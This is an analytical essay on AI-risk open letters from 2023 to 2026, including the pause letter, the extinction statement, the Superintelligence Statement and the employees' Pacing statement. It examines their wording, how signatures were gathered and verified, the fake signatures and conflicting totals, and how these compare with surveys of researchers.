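Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that the Center for AI Safety kept its statement short to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks or the remedies. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message". The organizer of an unrelated petition, which asked journalists not to reveal a blogger's real name, described the same experience in a comment under *Statement on AI Extinction*. The organizer said that avoiding any wider quarrel with the press had brought in more prominent signatories.

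Sam Altman, for example, signed only the shorter text. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), he had criticized the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune pointed out that the 22-word statement hardly contains more nuance. That is true, but a statement about priorities does not need the precise boundary that a demand to stop certain training runs does.

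The pause letter has tens of thousands of signatures, while the extinction statement had about 350 at its launch. These totals don't show whether a single sentence attracts more signers than a list of demands, because the Future of Life Institute invited the general public to sign the letter, while the Center for AI Safety was collecting signatures from experts and public figures.

### Signing without agreeing

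Many people sign a text even if they reject parts of it, contrary to what the calculation assumes. For *Why They're Worried*, an MIT course paper that was not peer-reviewed, the students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 of the contributors. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that he had weighed it up.

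They had other reasons to sign. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious, and others saw the demand mainly as a way to make news and get the attention of regulators or the public. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, thought nothing else would have attracted as much media coverage.

About three quarters of the people the students wrote to did not contribute, and signatories with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves, so the interviews cannot show what proportion of all signatories had doubts. They do show that when an organizer adds claims to a letter, people may still sign without agreeing with every claim, which makes their signatures weaker evidence of support. The Future of Life Institute accepted this, writing that it was "OK" if not all signatories agreed with it completely.

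A very short text has the opposite weakness. Signing it commits a person to little, so readers learn little from the signature. They can't tell from the extinction statement whether its signatories expect the danger in five years or fifty, whether they fear a system out of control or a terrorist with a capable AI assistant, or whether they would support any new law. A government could endorse the statement and do nothing without breaking a promise.

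The 22-word sentence asserts that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority, but it also assumes that the risk exists. The security expert Bruce Schneier accepted the first claim without noticing the second. Two days after the launch, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed but did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as saying that AI belongs in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons and deserves as much effort. He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction".

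Specific demands also have a longer-term drawback. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi wrote that he had declined to sign the pause letter but was at first glad it existed, a reaction he later came to see as a mistake. He said opponents had used the letter for years to mock anyone worried about advanced AI, as if all of them had wanted that pause. A letter with a specific number and date can look foolish later, which may also embarrass people who never signed it.

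Others think caution is the greater danger. Some supporters of an AI bill believed it had failed because it was slightly too controversial. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* draws the opposite lesson from what politicians said about the bill. Senator Ted Cruz talked about competition with China, and J.D. Vance about rules that would protect established companies from new ones. The paper argues that they had not understood that the bill was about extinction, so making it milder would not have helped. This is an argument for being plain about the danger, but it doesn't count against short texts, since the extinction statement makes a milder request than the pause letter and is much blunter about what might happen.

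The Pacing statement, which employees wrote in 2026, instead makes a concrete request of the US government and does not mention extinction. Zvi praised the employees for saying about as much as they could without losing signatories.

### Common knowledge

The Center for AI Safety wanted to create common knowledge because it believed experts had misjudged one another's views. Hendrycks told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many of their colleagues were privately worried. He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

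If he was right, the experts needed only to learn openly what the others already thought, not to persuade one another. A researcher can learn in a private conversation that one colleague is worried. Everybody can learn from a published survey what percentage are worried, but not who they are, so a researcher who raises the subject in a meeting still cannot tell who will agree. A public list of signatories lets everybody see who is worried. Anyone who mentions extinction after reading it knows that the others in the room have probably heard that Geoffrey Hinton signed.

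An ambiguous statement can create mistaken common knowledge if readers misinterpret it in the same way. Schneier was surprised when newspapers reported that experts had warned of extinction. Readers who saw his name on the statement would have assumed that he feared extinction and that other readers believed this too.

### Why organizers collect signatures in private

People differ in how many others must sign a controversial statement before they will. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, built a simple mathematical model of such decisions. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before the benefits of joining exceed the costs for that person, who then joins too. His main example was a riot, but he suggested that the model also fits strikes, voting and leaving a boring lecture.

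If ten researchers each have a different threshold from 0 to 9 and can see who has already signed, the one with threshold 0 signs first. The one with threshold 1 then sees one name and signs, the one with threshold 2 sees two names and signs, and so on until all ten have signed.

If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first researcher still signs, but nobody else is willing to sign a letter with only one name, so the signing stops there.

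| Names already on the list | People willing to be on it, original group | People willing to be on it, after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | **1** |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |

Let F(*n*) be the number of people whose threshold is *n* or lower. If *n* people have signed, F(*n*) will have signed after the next round, and the list stops growing when F(*n*) equals *n*. This happens only at ten signatures in the original group, but also at one in the changed group.

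The two groups are almost identical, with average thresholds of 4.5 and 4.6, but an outsider who saw only the results would report a united profession in the first case and a lone eccentric in the second. Granovetter made the same point about his rioters and warned against inferring what individuals want from what a crowd does. A long list of signatures may reflect good organizing as much as strong opinions, and a short one does not show that everyone else disagrees.

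An organizer can get everyone in the changed group to sign by asking them in private. Two of the researchers have a threshold of 2, so neither will follow the first signatory alone. If both agree at the same time, each has two co-signatories, and the remaining seven then follow. The organizer only has to promise to withhold all names until the list is long enough and then publish them together, so that nobody's name ever appears alone.

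The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute both sought signatures privately before publishing. According to Roose, the Center for AI Safety first shared its sentence with a few well-known experts, including Hinton, who had left Google that month. The sentence then reached the major laboratories, where some employees signed. Struckman and Kupiec report that the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures from hundreds of leading researchers and people in industry weeks before it published the pause letter. This method depends on discretion, so the early leak of the pause letter was a real problem.

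Wording affects each person's threshold, the number of others who must sign before they will. A researcher might sign a sentence about priorities after one respected colleague has signed, but a call for a moratorium only after fifty have. The simple threshold model also counts every name equally, whereas one signature from Hinton may have influenced people as much as dozens from strangers. The model explains how concern could stay hidden and then appear all at once. It cannot establish that this happened in 2023, because that would require data on what each person was waiting for.

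### "Global priority"

On the day the extinction statement appeared, the philosopher Seth Lazar and two AI researchers published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), which objected to nearly every part of its wording. They argued that global priorities should be the most important and most urgent problems. If existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they said, the executives who signed should shut down their data centres at once. But if the danger is still some way off and depends on a scientific advance that nobody can predict, they considered other harms from AI more urgent.

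They suspected that most signatories held the second view. Hendrycks largely accepted that the danger lay in the future but denied that this made it less pressing. He said in the Center for AI Safety's press release that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 and that it was "not too early to put guardrails in place".

The dilemma leaves out Hendrycks's position that a danger can be years away and still need attention now if the defences take years to build. The Asilomar guidelines alone took more than a year to write. But the sentence does not mention lead times, so a signatory could equally have meant that governments should begin in 2040. The statement also calls the risk "a" global priority, which allows for other priorities and does not rank them.

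Lazar and colleagues also found the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" ambiguous. They thought it implied an AI system acting on its own, whereas they considered people using AI negligently or maliciously likely to cause the same harms sooner. The phrase literally covers both, but the press release supports their reading, because Hendrycks listed malicious use among the "immediate" risks and then discussed the threat that future AIs could pose to human existence.

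### The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war

Hendrycks meant "alongside" as a comparison of effort. He said in the press release that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed "the same level of effort". Schneier also read the sentence that way, and thought spending as much on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". They could agree on how much work was needed even though they disagreed about whether AI could kill everyone.

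Lazar and colleagues thought that comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war made it seem more pressing than it was. In May 2023 they considered the COVID-19 pandemic still under way, and Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. They also noticed that climate change was missing from the list.

Comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war is a reasonable way to describe how much effort the risk deserves, because the stakes would justify a lot of work even if the probability were modest. But the comparison is misleading about the evidence. Pandemics and nuclear explosions have already killed people, and scientists can study how, whereas the signatories were worried about a kind of AI system that nobody had built.

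### Six months or longer

Some people who sympathized with the pause letter refused to sign it because it seemed to say that experts could write the necessary safety protocols in six months. They imagined the laboratories pausing, agreeing on protocols and announcing that systems built to them were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. A signatory who then objected that no protocols existed that could ensure this would look dishonest.

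The usual reply is that the letter calls for a pause of "at least 6 months", so anyone who thinks the protocols will take ten years, or doubts they are possible, can read it as support for a much longer one. The Future of Life Institute added that the measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and that the pause could help create the political will for them.

This reply defends the letter's wording but conflicts with what the institute said elsewhere. On the same page, the institute summarized its demand as a pause "for 6 months", without the "at least". It also answered the fear that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was not long enough for that. That answer works only if the pause ends after about six months, not if it continues until the protocols are ready. A reader could take the letter as a request for a short precaution with few drawbacks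 or for an open-ended halt, and the institute relied on each reading when it was convenient.

The standard for ending the pause, "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", was also stricter than the precedent offered for it. In a note to that phrase, the Future of Life Institute said there was ample legal precedent and quoted the OECD's AI principles, under which AI systems must not "pose unreasonable safety risk". A system can meet the OECD test and still carry some risk that people consider worth taking. It would be much harder to show that a new and poorly understood system was safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

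### Who decides about consensus and buy-in

The Superintelligence Statement sets conditions instead of a time limit, which avoids the argument over a six-month pause. But it does not say who decides whether the conditions have been met. "Broad scientific consensus" might mean a vote of a national academy, a survey of AI researchers or the absence of prominent dissenters. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has disagreed with them about extinction for years, so there would never be a consensus if every leading scientist had a veto. The statement also does not say whose public must give its support.

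The Future of Life Institute's poll is the closest thing to a test, and Hardin cited it as evidence that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in. But the 64 percent who wanted nobody to build it yet were answering a question about scientific agreement. A respondent could have meant that scientific agreement would be enough, in which case also requiring public buy-in would add nothing. The poll also covered only one country.

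Dean Ball became the best-known critic of this vagueness. Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball* says he had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He and others argued on social media about what the statement meant, and Zvi, who had signed it, collected the exchange. Ball called the statement counterproductive and said that any concrete version of the policy would be much less pleasant to sign, partly because enforcing it might require a very powerful global body. He particularly disliked a ban "until proven safe" because he could not see how the research needed to prove safety would go ahead. He said he would have kept quiet if the text had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence.

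This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed. He supposed that the institute had added the conditions as a compromise to attract people like Ball. Zvi doubted that Ball would have accepted a permanent ban. Still, the exchange shows that a qualification meant to make a text more acceptable can also reduce support.

The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements, arguing that they establish that people care and that others can then work out the details. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, compared the prohibition to the campaign against child labour, saying that people were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

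With his analogy, Tegmark answers the complaint that a demand must come with a finished law, but the analogy works less well for definitions. Legislators could settle on an age for "child" by looking at the children working in factories, and they could correct a mistake the following year. But the institute itself assumes that a mistake with superintelligence might be permanent.

### Stuart Russell's reading

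Stuart Russell described the statement in less drastic terms, as merely requiring adequate safety measures. He added that the technology's own developers give it a significant chance of causing extinction. On his reading, the statement resembles the rules for new medicines, which companies may not sell until they have shown a regulator that the drugs are safe enough.

The comparison helps with the first condition, since medicines need approval before sale and nobody says they are banned. But drug companies know which agency will judge them and what evidence it requires, and the statement specifies neither. Companies may also develop and test a medicine before it is approved, whereas the statement would prohibit development itself. Ball objected that someone would have to decide which experiments count as safety research and which as prohibited development.

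Russell's reading does not account for the second condition, public buy-in, which is about consent. A superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would still be prohibited if most people did not want to live with it. A commenter on Zvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions, and concluded that the text was an excuse to stop AI more or less forever. Zvi did not think anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe either, but he interpreted the requirement as reducing the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most other dangers.

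### Recognizing superintelligence before it exists

The Future of Life Institute's two definitions of superintelligence both describe what a finished system can do. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) does the same, defining it as AI "vastly more capable than humans". The obvious way to test whether a system meets any of these definitions is to build it and measure it, but by then it is too late for a ban to prevent it from being built.

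Zvi proposed a practical reading, under which nobody should be allowed, under present conditions, to take a step that has a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. This test can be applied before the system exists, but it requires a forecast. One competent researcher might put the chance for a planned training run at one in a thousand, and another might put it at one in five. The text does not specify whose estimate counts or how large a chance is too large.

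Total computation, the measure suggested for the pause letter, is easy to check in advance but only loosely related to the danger. A law against superintelligence would probably need several such indirect measures, with limits low enough to leave a margin for error. Lower limits would cover more ordinary AI research and bring the policy closer to the general halt that critics such as Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, accused the signatories of wanting.

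Zvi answered Krishnan by pointing out that the statement's loudest opponents did not expect superintelligence within a few years. If they were right, a sensible prohibition would hardly affect anyone in the meantime. That was a fair reply in October 2025. But by July 2026, employees of the leading companies wrote in the Pacing statement that their employers believed they "could be close to automating AI research". Being that close would make it much harder to tell which ordinary training run might need to be prohibited.

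## Who signed and how signatures were checked

Organizers offer the names under these statements as evidence, so it matters whether the people named exist and agreed to sign. The Future of Life Institute did not have enough checks in place to verify signatures when the pause letter came out, and the letter listed several famous people who had not signed it.

### False names on the pause letter

While the letter was still under embargo, the names of Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared at the top of its list of signatories. Altman's was especially odd, because he would have been asking his own company to stop training its next model. According to Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's vice-president, replied that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting as soon as it found out. Altman's name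 reappeared after the embargo ended, and the rapper Ja Rule's name seems to have reached the top of the list.

Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, which relays a report in the Guardian, adds the names of Xi Jinping, the president of China, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist. Few readers can have believed the entry for Xi, which misspelled the name of his country. LeCun's did more harm because he is one of the best-known researchers in the field and his signature was plausible. He had to announce on Twitter that he did not support the letter.

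Finding these names took no special methods. Some were absurd, LeCun denied signing, and journalists checked others by asking. A Reuters reporter confirmed that Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque had signed, and Max Tegmark vouched for Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. But these checks only work for famous people. If someone had entered the name of a little-known lecturer, the lecturer might never have noticed, and no journalist would have called. Several people who work in AI told Gorrell that the list was "basically impossible to vet" and that they did not trust it.

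The underlying mistake was apparently that the Future of Life Institute published names first and removed the false ones later. The two organizers of the petition about the blogger's real name had read every submission before adding it, which delayed new signatures by an hour or two but kept out most of the fakes. The institute blamed malicious submissions after the early leak, which would explain the first false names but not why Altman's name reappeared after the launch.

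The Future of Life Institute then stopped adding names to the public list so that its vetting could catch up, but it kept collecting signatures. It also checked the people near the top directly. On 31 March it said that all signatories "on top of the list are genuine", but it gave no such assurance about the others.

The Future of Life Institute now says that every published signatory of its open letters has confirmed an e-mail address and passed filters for spam and duplicates, and that a member of a vetting team has looked at each entry. It calls a signature "verified" only if it has also been in direct contact with the person or found a public statement in which they say they signed. This general description does not establish which of these steps existed in March 2023.

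Confirming an e-mail address is a weak check by itself. It proves that whoever filled in the form can read mail sent to that address, which stops a prankster from using LeCun's real address but not from opening a free account in his name. An address at a university or company is much better evidence, because the employer gave it to a particular person.

### The Center for AI Safety's bar

The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement two months later and checked signatures more carefully. According to its press release, it verified signatories "through email confirmation or personal contact". The center had built a confirmation system before the launch and counted a signature only once the person had confirmed it from a work address. Some genuine signatories overlooked the confirmation message, so the center made it more noticeable. Its helpers still had to examine submissions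 from addresses they could not link to the person named.

The center was also selective about whose names it published, because it believed this would give the list more authority. The selection took time, and few new names appeared in the first days. One supporter complained that well-known people could sign and then not find their own names on the list, and that public attention would fade quickly. The supporter also said that a worried academic gains little from knowing that Geoffrey Hinton signed, and would find it more useful to know who had signed at their own university, since they might work with those people.

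This was a fair criticism, given that the center wanted to help people who had kept quiet about extinction recognize one another. A selective list can impress outsiders, but it is less useful for that purpose. The roughly 350 names at the launch included only people the center considered notable enough to list, and nobody outside the center knows how many others had tried to sign.

### Signatures from Eko

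On launch day, people could sign the Future of Life Institute's Superintelligence Statement on its own website or through Eko, an organization that hosts online petitions. Someone who shared both links on a forum guessed that Eko checked signatures less strictly, protected signatories' privacy and added to the same total, but this is unconfirmed.

If it is right, the published total combines signatures from people whose names the institute had reviewed with signatures from people who had filled in a petition form. Collecting both is acceptable, and many people have good reasons to keep their names off a public list. But the institute's page gives only the total, so readers cannot tell how many signatures received the fuller check.

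### Named and anonymous employees

The organizers of the Pacing statement had to check both who signatories were and where they worked, and used corporate e-mail addresses to do it. Such addresses are hard for outsiders to fake. They also let the organizers accept signatories who wanted to stay anonymous in public, since the address showed that a real employee had signed. Readers cannot check a signatory listed only as "Anonymous" and an employer, so they have to trust the organizers about those entries. Anonymous signatories also have to trust their employer a little, because a company can usually read mail on its own system.

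A copy of the public list from 28 July 2026, the first day, has 1,134 signatories (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Of these, 867 gave their names and 267, or 24 percent, did not. Seventy added a public comment.

The address check establishes employment but not expertise. Most signatories near the top of the list are senior researchers and executives, but those further down also include recruiters, account executives, a content producer and a lawyer. The statement correctly describes them as employees of AI companies, but a headline calling them "AI researchers" would be wrong. Affiliations also go out of date. Jacob Coxon signed as an Anthropic employee and resigned in September, saying that people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*.

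### Totals that disagree

| Statement | Published total | Date | What the number probably counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | More than 1,100 | End of March 2023 | Names on the public list |
| Pause letter | More than 50,000 | Within two months of publication | Everyone who had filled in the form |
| Pause letter | 31,810 | The letter's own page | Signatures that passed the checks |
| Extinction statement | About 350 | 30 May 2023 | Names above the center's bar |
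| Superintelligence Statement | More than 800 | 22 October 2025 | Signatures collected before the launch |
| Superintelligence Statement | 134,015 | June 2026 | All signatures, perhaps including Eko's |
| Pacing statement | 1,134 | 28 July 2026 | Named and anonymous employees |
| Pacing statement | 1,324 | 2 August 2026 | The same |

Two counts of the pause letter's signatures appear to conflict. Struckman and Kupiec, the MIT students who interviewed early signatories, wrote in the spring of 2023 that the letter had over 50,000 signatures. The letter's own page gives 31,810. On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that more than 30,000 people had signed, which is consistent with the lower count.

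A total that falls by more than a third in a year cannot have counted the same thing both times. The likeliest explanation is the vetting. The institute went on collecting signatures while it held back new names, so it had one number for submissions and a smaller one for signatures it had accepted. The gap was already visible in the first week. On 31 March the Future of Life Institute claimed more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors, which makes at least 3,300 people even before counting anyone else. Yet newspapers reported about 1,800 signatures in all the next day. (They may also have mistaken the number of chief executives for the total.)

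The institute does not seem to have explained the difference, so it is only an inference that vetting accounts for it. If that inference is correct, 31,810 is the better figure to cite, and at least 18,000 submissions failed or never completed the checks. Those submissions were not necessarily all fraudulent, since people sign twice, mistype their addresses and ignore confirmation messages.

The Pacing statement's totals are easier to reconcile because they rise with time. The list had 1,134 names on the first day. Zvi then reported 1,224, and the software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324, which is 17 percent more than on the first day. Most signatories had signed before the statement became public, as one would expect if the organizers had collected names in private.

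The Superintelligence Statement has about four times as many signatures as the pause letter, but the two counts are not a reliable measure of how much concern about AI has grown. The newer statement is shorter, celebrities publicized it, and a petition organization helped collect names.

### Fields, employers, countries and politics

None of the organizers of the three central texts has published a full breakdown of who signed. They publish selected names and a few categories, which they choose because the people are impressive.

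The only large categories with counts available for the pause letter are the institute's, for chief executives and professors. "Chief executive" covers both Elon Musk and the founder of a company with two employees. The most conspicuous absence was OpenAI, whose model set the threshold for the pause. Fortune (2023) reported on 30 March that nobody from OpenAI had signed, though the institute was still checking new signatures. At least one Google DeepMind researcher, Victoria Krakovna, signed.

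The extinction statement had a much stronger list of signatories from within the field. The Center for AI Safety said they included people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, as well as scientists who worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and on every version of GPT. It also counted three Turing Award winners, but one of them, Martin Hellman, won for cryptography. His signature shows that an eminent computer scientist took the risk seriously, but the award doesn't make him an expert in AI.

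Meta's leaders did not sign the May 2023 statement, but by July 2026 the company's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, was among the first names on the Pacing statement. Dawn Song was also among them. The center had listed her in 2023 as the most cited scholar in computer security, and she signed the later statement as a vice-president for AI research at Meta.

Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed the extinction statement, but none of them signed the Superintelligence Statement in October 2025. The later statement called for a prohibition that would have applied to what their companies were trying to build, whereas the extinction statement contained no demands on those companies. The three had an obvious commercial reason not to sign, though they could also have thought the ban unwise. Of the three, only Amodei was among the executives at the top of the Pacing list.

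The political range of the signatories was widest in October 2025, when Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed the same statement. Their signatures are good evidence that the position does not belong to one party. But the institute needed only a few famous conservatives and a few famous Democrats to show a broad coalition, so the signatures are poor evidence of how many people on either side hold the position. A poll is far more informative about support among ordinary voters.

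There is even less information about signatories' countries. The Center for AI Safety mentioned professors at Chinese universities without saying how many. Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees came from five continents but were a small, self-selected group. Among the later texts, the scientists' letter of October 2026 is unusual because the number of countries represented was reported.

The Pacing statement is the easiest to break down, because the copy of its first-day list includes counts by employer. Anthropic, whose chief executive also signed, had 533 signatories, or 47 percent of the total. OpenAI had 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The other 18 came from smaller companies such as Thinking Machines, from Microsoft and Amazon, and in at least one case from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The Pacing statement does not ask for a ban, and its signatories include the best-known critic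 of the Superintelligence Statement, Dean Ball, who is listed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures.

### What the early signatories of the pause letter feared

Categories like these don't explain why people signed. To find out, Struckman and Kupiec e-mailed the first hundred signatories of the pause letter who had public e-mail addresses. They added nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, because they expected messages from an MIT address to get through. They asked for half-hour interviews and offered two short questionnaires to people who were too busy. They sent 143 e-mails and received 37 contributions, a response rate of 26 percent.

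The students admitted that the sample was exceptionally small and biased. They had also chosen early signatories, most of whom the institute had approached itself, so the answers are weak evidence about the tens of thousands who signed after seeing the news.

Every contributor thought that companies were developing AI too fast. The students traced their worries to companies releasing systems that nobody fully understood, after very little testing. Some contributors saw this as a research problem, since the tools for looking inside a model and aligning it with human intentions were still poor. Others saw it as bad engineering that nobody would accept in a bridge or an aircraft.

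The harms they expected were mostly ones that could happen without any superintelligence:

- convincing falsehoods, and a public that stops believing anything it reads
- people growing unhealthily attached to chatbots
- criminals and others misusing powerful models
- jobs disappearing faster than society can adapt
- a few companies gaining too much wealth and power
- systems that carry their designers' values into other cultures
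- damage to the environment

Extinction was much less prominent. The students write that a "large majority" did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter, borrowing the second phrase from an anonymous contributor. They give no count, so this could mean two thirds of the group or nearly all of it. Benjamin Rosman, the roboticist, was among those who came closer to the argument about extinction. He said that developers normally release software, see what goes wrong and revise it, but that with AI there might be a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right".

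Hardly any of these signatories expected a pause. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, signed even though he thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong. Alan Winfield signed to draw attention to the risks, but said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will."

The interviews therefore support only the claim that a varied group of experts thought AI was moving too fast and considered a public letter worth signing. They do not apply to the extinction statement, because its single sentence is much harder to sign with something else in mind.

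### A count without a denominator

To judge how widely experts support a statement, a reader needs to know how many people had the chance to sign it. If one organizer invites 400 experts and another invites 7,000, and each gets 350 signatures, the published lists are the same length, but support is 88 percent in the first case and 5 percent in the second.

Organizers seldom publish how many people they asked to sign, and an open petition has no clear equivalent of that number. Someone who did not sign may have disagreed, liked the idea but not the wording, feared an employer's reaction or never heard of the statement, and the list of signatures cannot show which. Because the list records only support, it can also grow while opinion turns against the statement.

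The Pacing statement comes closest to having a defined pool of possible signatories, because only people at AI companies were supposed to sign. The share who signed still depends on whom one counts. Google has well over 100,000 employees, most of whom do not develop AI, so its 191 signatories are a negligible share of the company but a larger share of its AI researchers. Working out how much more common concern is at Anthropic, with 533 signatures, than at Meta, with 62, would require knowing the size of each company's research staff.

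A survey starts with a defined group and reports how many of its members answered. The research group AI Impacts has run several surveys of AI researchers, and one from autumn 2023 is well suited to comparison with the two statements of that year. For that survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15 percent.

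Survey respondents gave a median probability of 5 percent that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10 percent in a version of the question specifically about humans failing to control AI. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. These answers cover more than extinction, because people could survive and still permanently lose control of their future.

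The low response rate is a serious weakness. If everyone who ignored the survey would have put the chance below 10 percent, only 6 to 8 percent of all the researchers contacted would have put it at 10 percent or more. If they would all have put it at 10 percent or more, the share would be above 90 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but nobody can calculate even these rough limits for the extinction statement. The survey invitation also left out hints about the subject so that worried people would not be especially keen to take part, whereas an organizer collecting signatures shows people the conclusion and asks for supporters.

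The survey also recorded how likely respondents thought such an outcome was, which a signature cannot show. Someone who gave the median estimate of 5 percent could reasonably sign the extinction statement, since a one-in-twenty chance of killing everyone would deserve a great deal of effort. A colleague with the same estimate might refuse because other problems seemed more pressing. The survey is therefore better evidence than the signatures of how common the worry was among researchers in 2023, and it supports the Center for AI Safety's belief that many experts shared it.

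## Statements by employees of AI companies

A survey can show how common a worry is among researchers, but most respondents have never used the systems that AI companies are still testing. Employees of those companies have, and some of them risk a job or valuable shares by speaking in public, which makes their warnings harder to dismiss as insincere.

Employees with access to unreleased systems are better witnesses to the speed of AI progress than to the danger of extinction. An engineer at Anthropic can see how much of the company's research AI already does and how a new model behaves in tests, but has never seen a superintelligence and has to guess, just as a professor does, whether one would kill everyone. Employees also seldom publish their evidence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but said it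 would be reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models.

An employee who criticizes their company's contracts takes a much greater personal risk than one who signs a statement that the chief executive has also signed.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to let their staff speak about risks. Seven of the thirteen signatories gave their names, but of those seven only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was a current employee. The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented some of the employees and discussed this work in *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024).

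The employees warned that losing control of autonomous AI systems could lead to human extinction, but they did not ask anyone to build AI more slowly. They argued that companies know things about their systems' abilities and safeguards that they have little duty to share with governments and none to share with the public, so employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Confidentiality agreements, they said, kept those employees quiet. Whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

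They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with shares an employee has already earned.
2. It will provide an anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to a qualified independent organization.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
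4. It will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories attached a condition to the fourth principle. Once a proper anonymous channel existed, they accepted that employees should use it first.

The first principle responded to an OpenAI practice. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticize it, under threat of losing their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had refused. Sam Altman apologized, and OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the promises. This all happened before the letter appeared, so the press deserves more credit for the change than the signatories do. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI had also announced a new safety committee a week before the letter, and that many of the committee's members already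 sat on the company's board.

Some changes came after the letter. In October 2024 Anthropic committed in its safety policy not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people raising safety concerns. OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing policy. A 2025 California law required large developers to give certain employees an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers. These steps cover parts of the first two principles, but former OpenAI employees had also complained to the US securities regulator in the meantime, and nobody can separate the letter's influence from that of their complaint. No leading company seems to have accepted the fourth principle.

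### The text of the Pacing statement

Nanda and another of the thirteen, Daniel Ziegler, signed the Pacing statement in July 2026. This time, people who run the laboratories supported the statement, and some of them contributed to it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organize it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

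The text, which Zvi copied in full, has two short paragraphs and a request. The signatories say that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this isn't guaranteed. Their premise is that the leading companies believe they may soon automate AI research. They say nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, but that progress might become so fast that people could no longer understand or control the results.

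The signatories argue that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They say that no company or country can easily slow down alone, because competitors would overtake it, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They therefore ask the US government to support international work on these tools, both technical and governance-related, so that the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They say this would build on existing work to monitor the release of new models, and Zvi took that description as an attempt to make the request attractive to the White House.

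The signatories do not say what the tools would be, who would use them or what event would justify using them. They also avoid the word "extinction" and do not describe what might happen after people lost control. A reader could take "emerging risks" to mean either the end of the human race or more break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, suspected that this ambiguity was deliberate. Zvi agreed that it was and approved of it.

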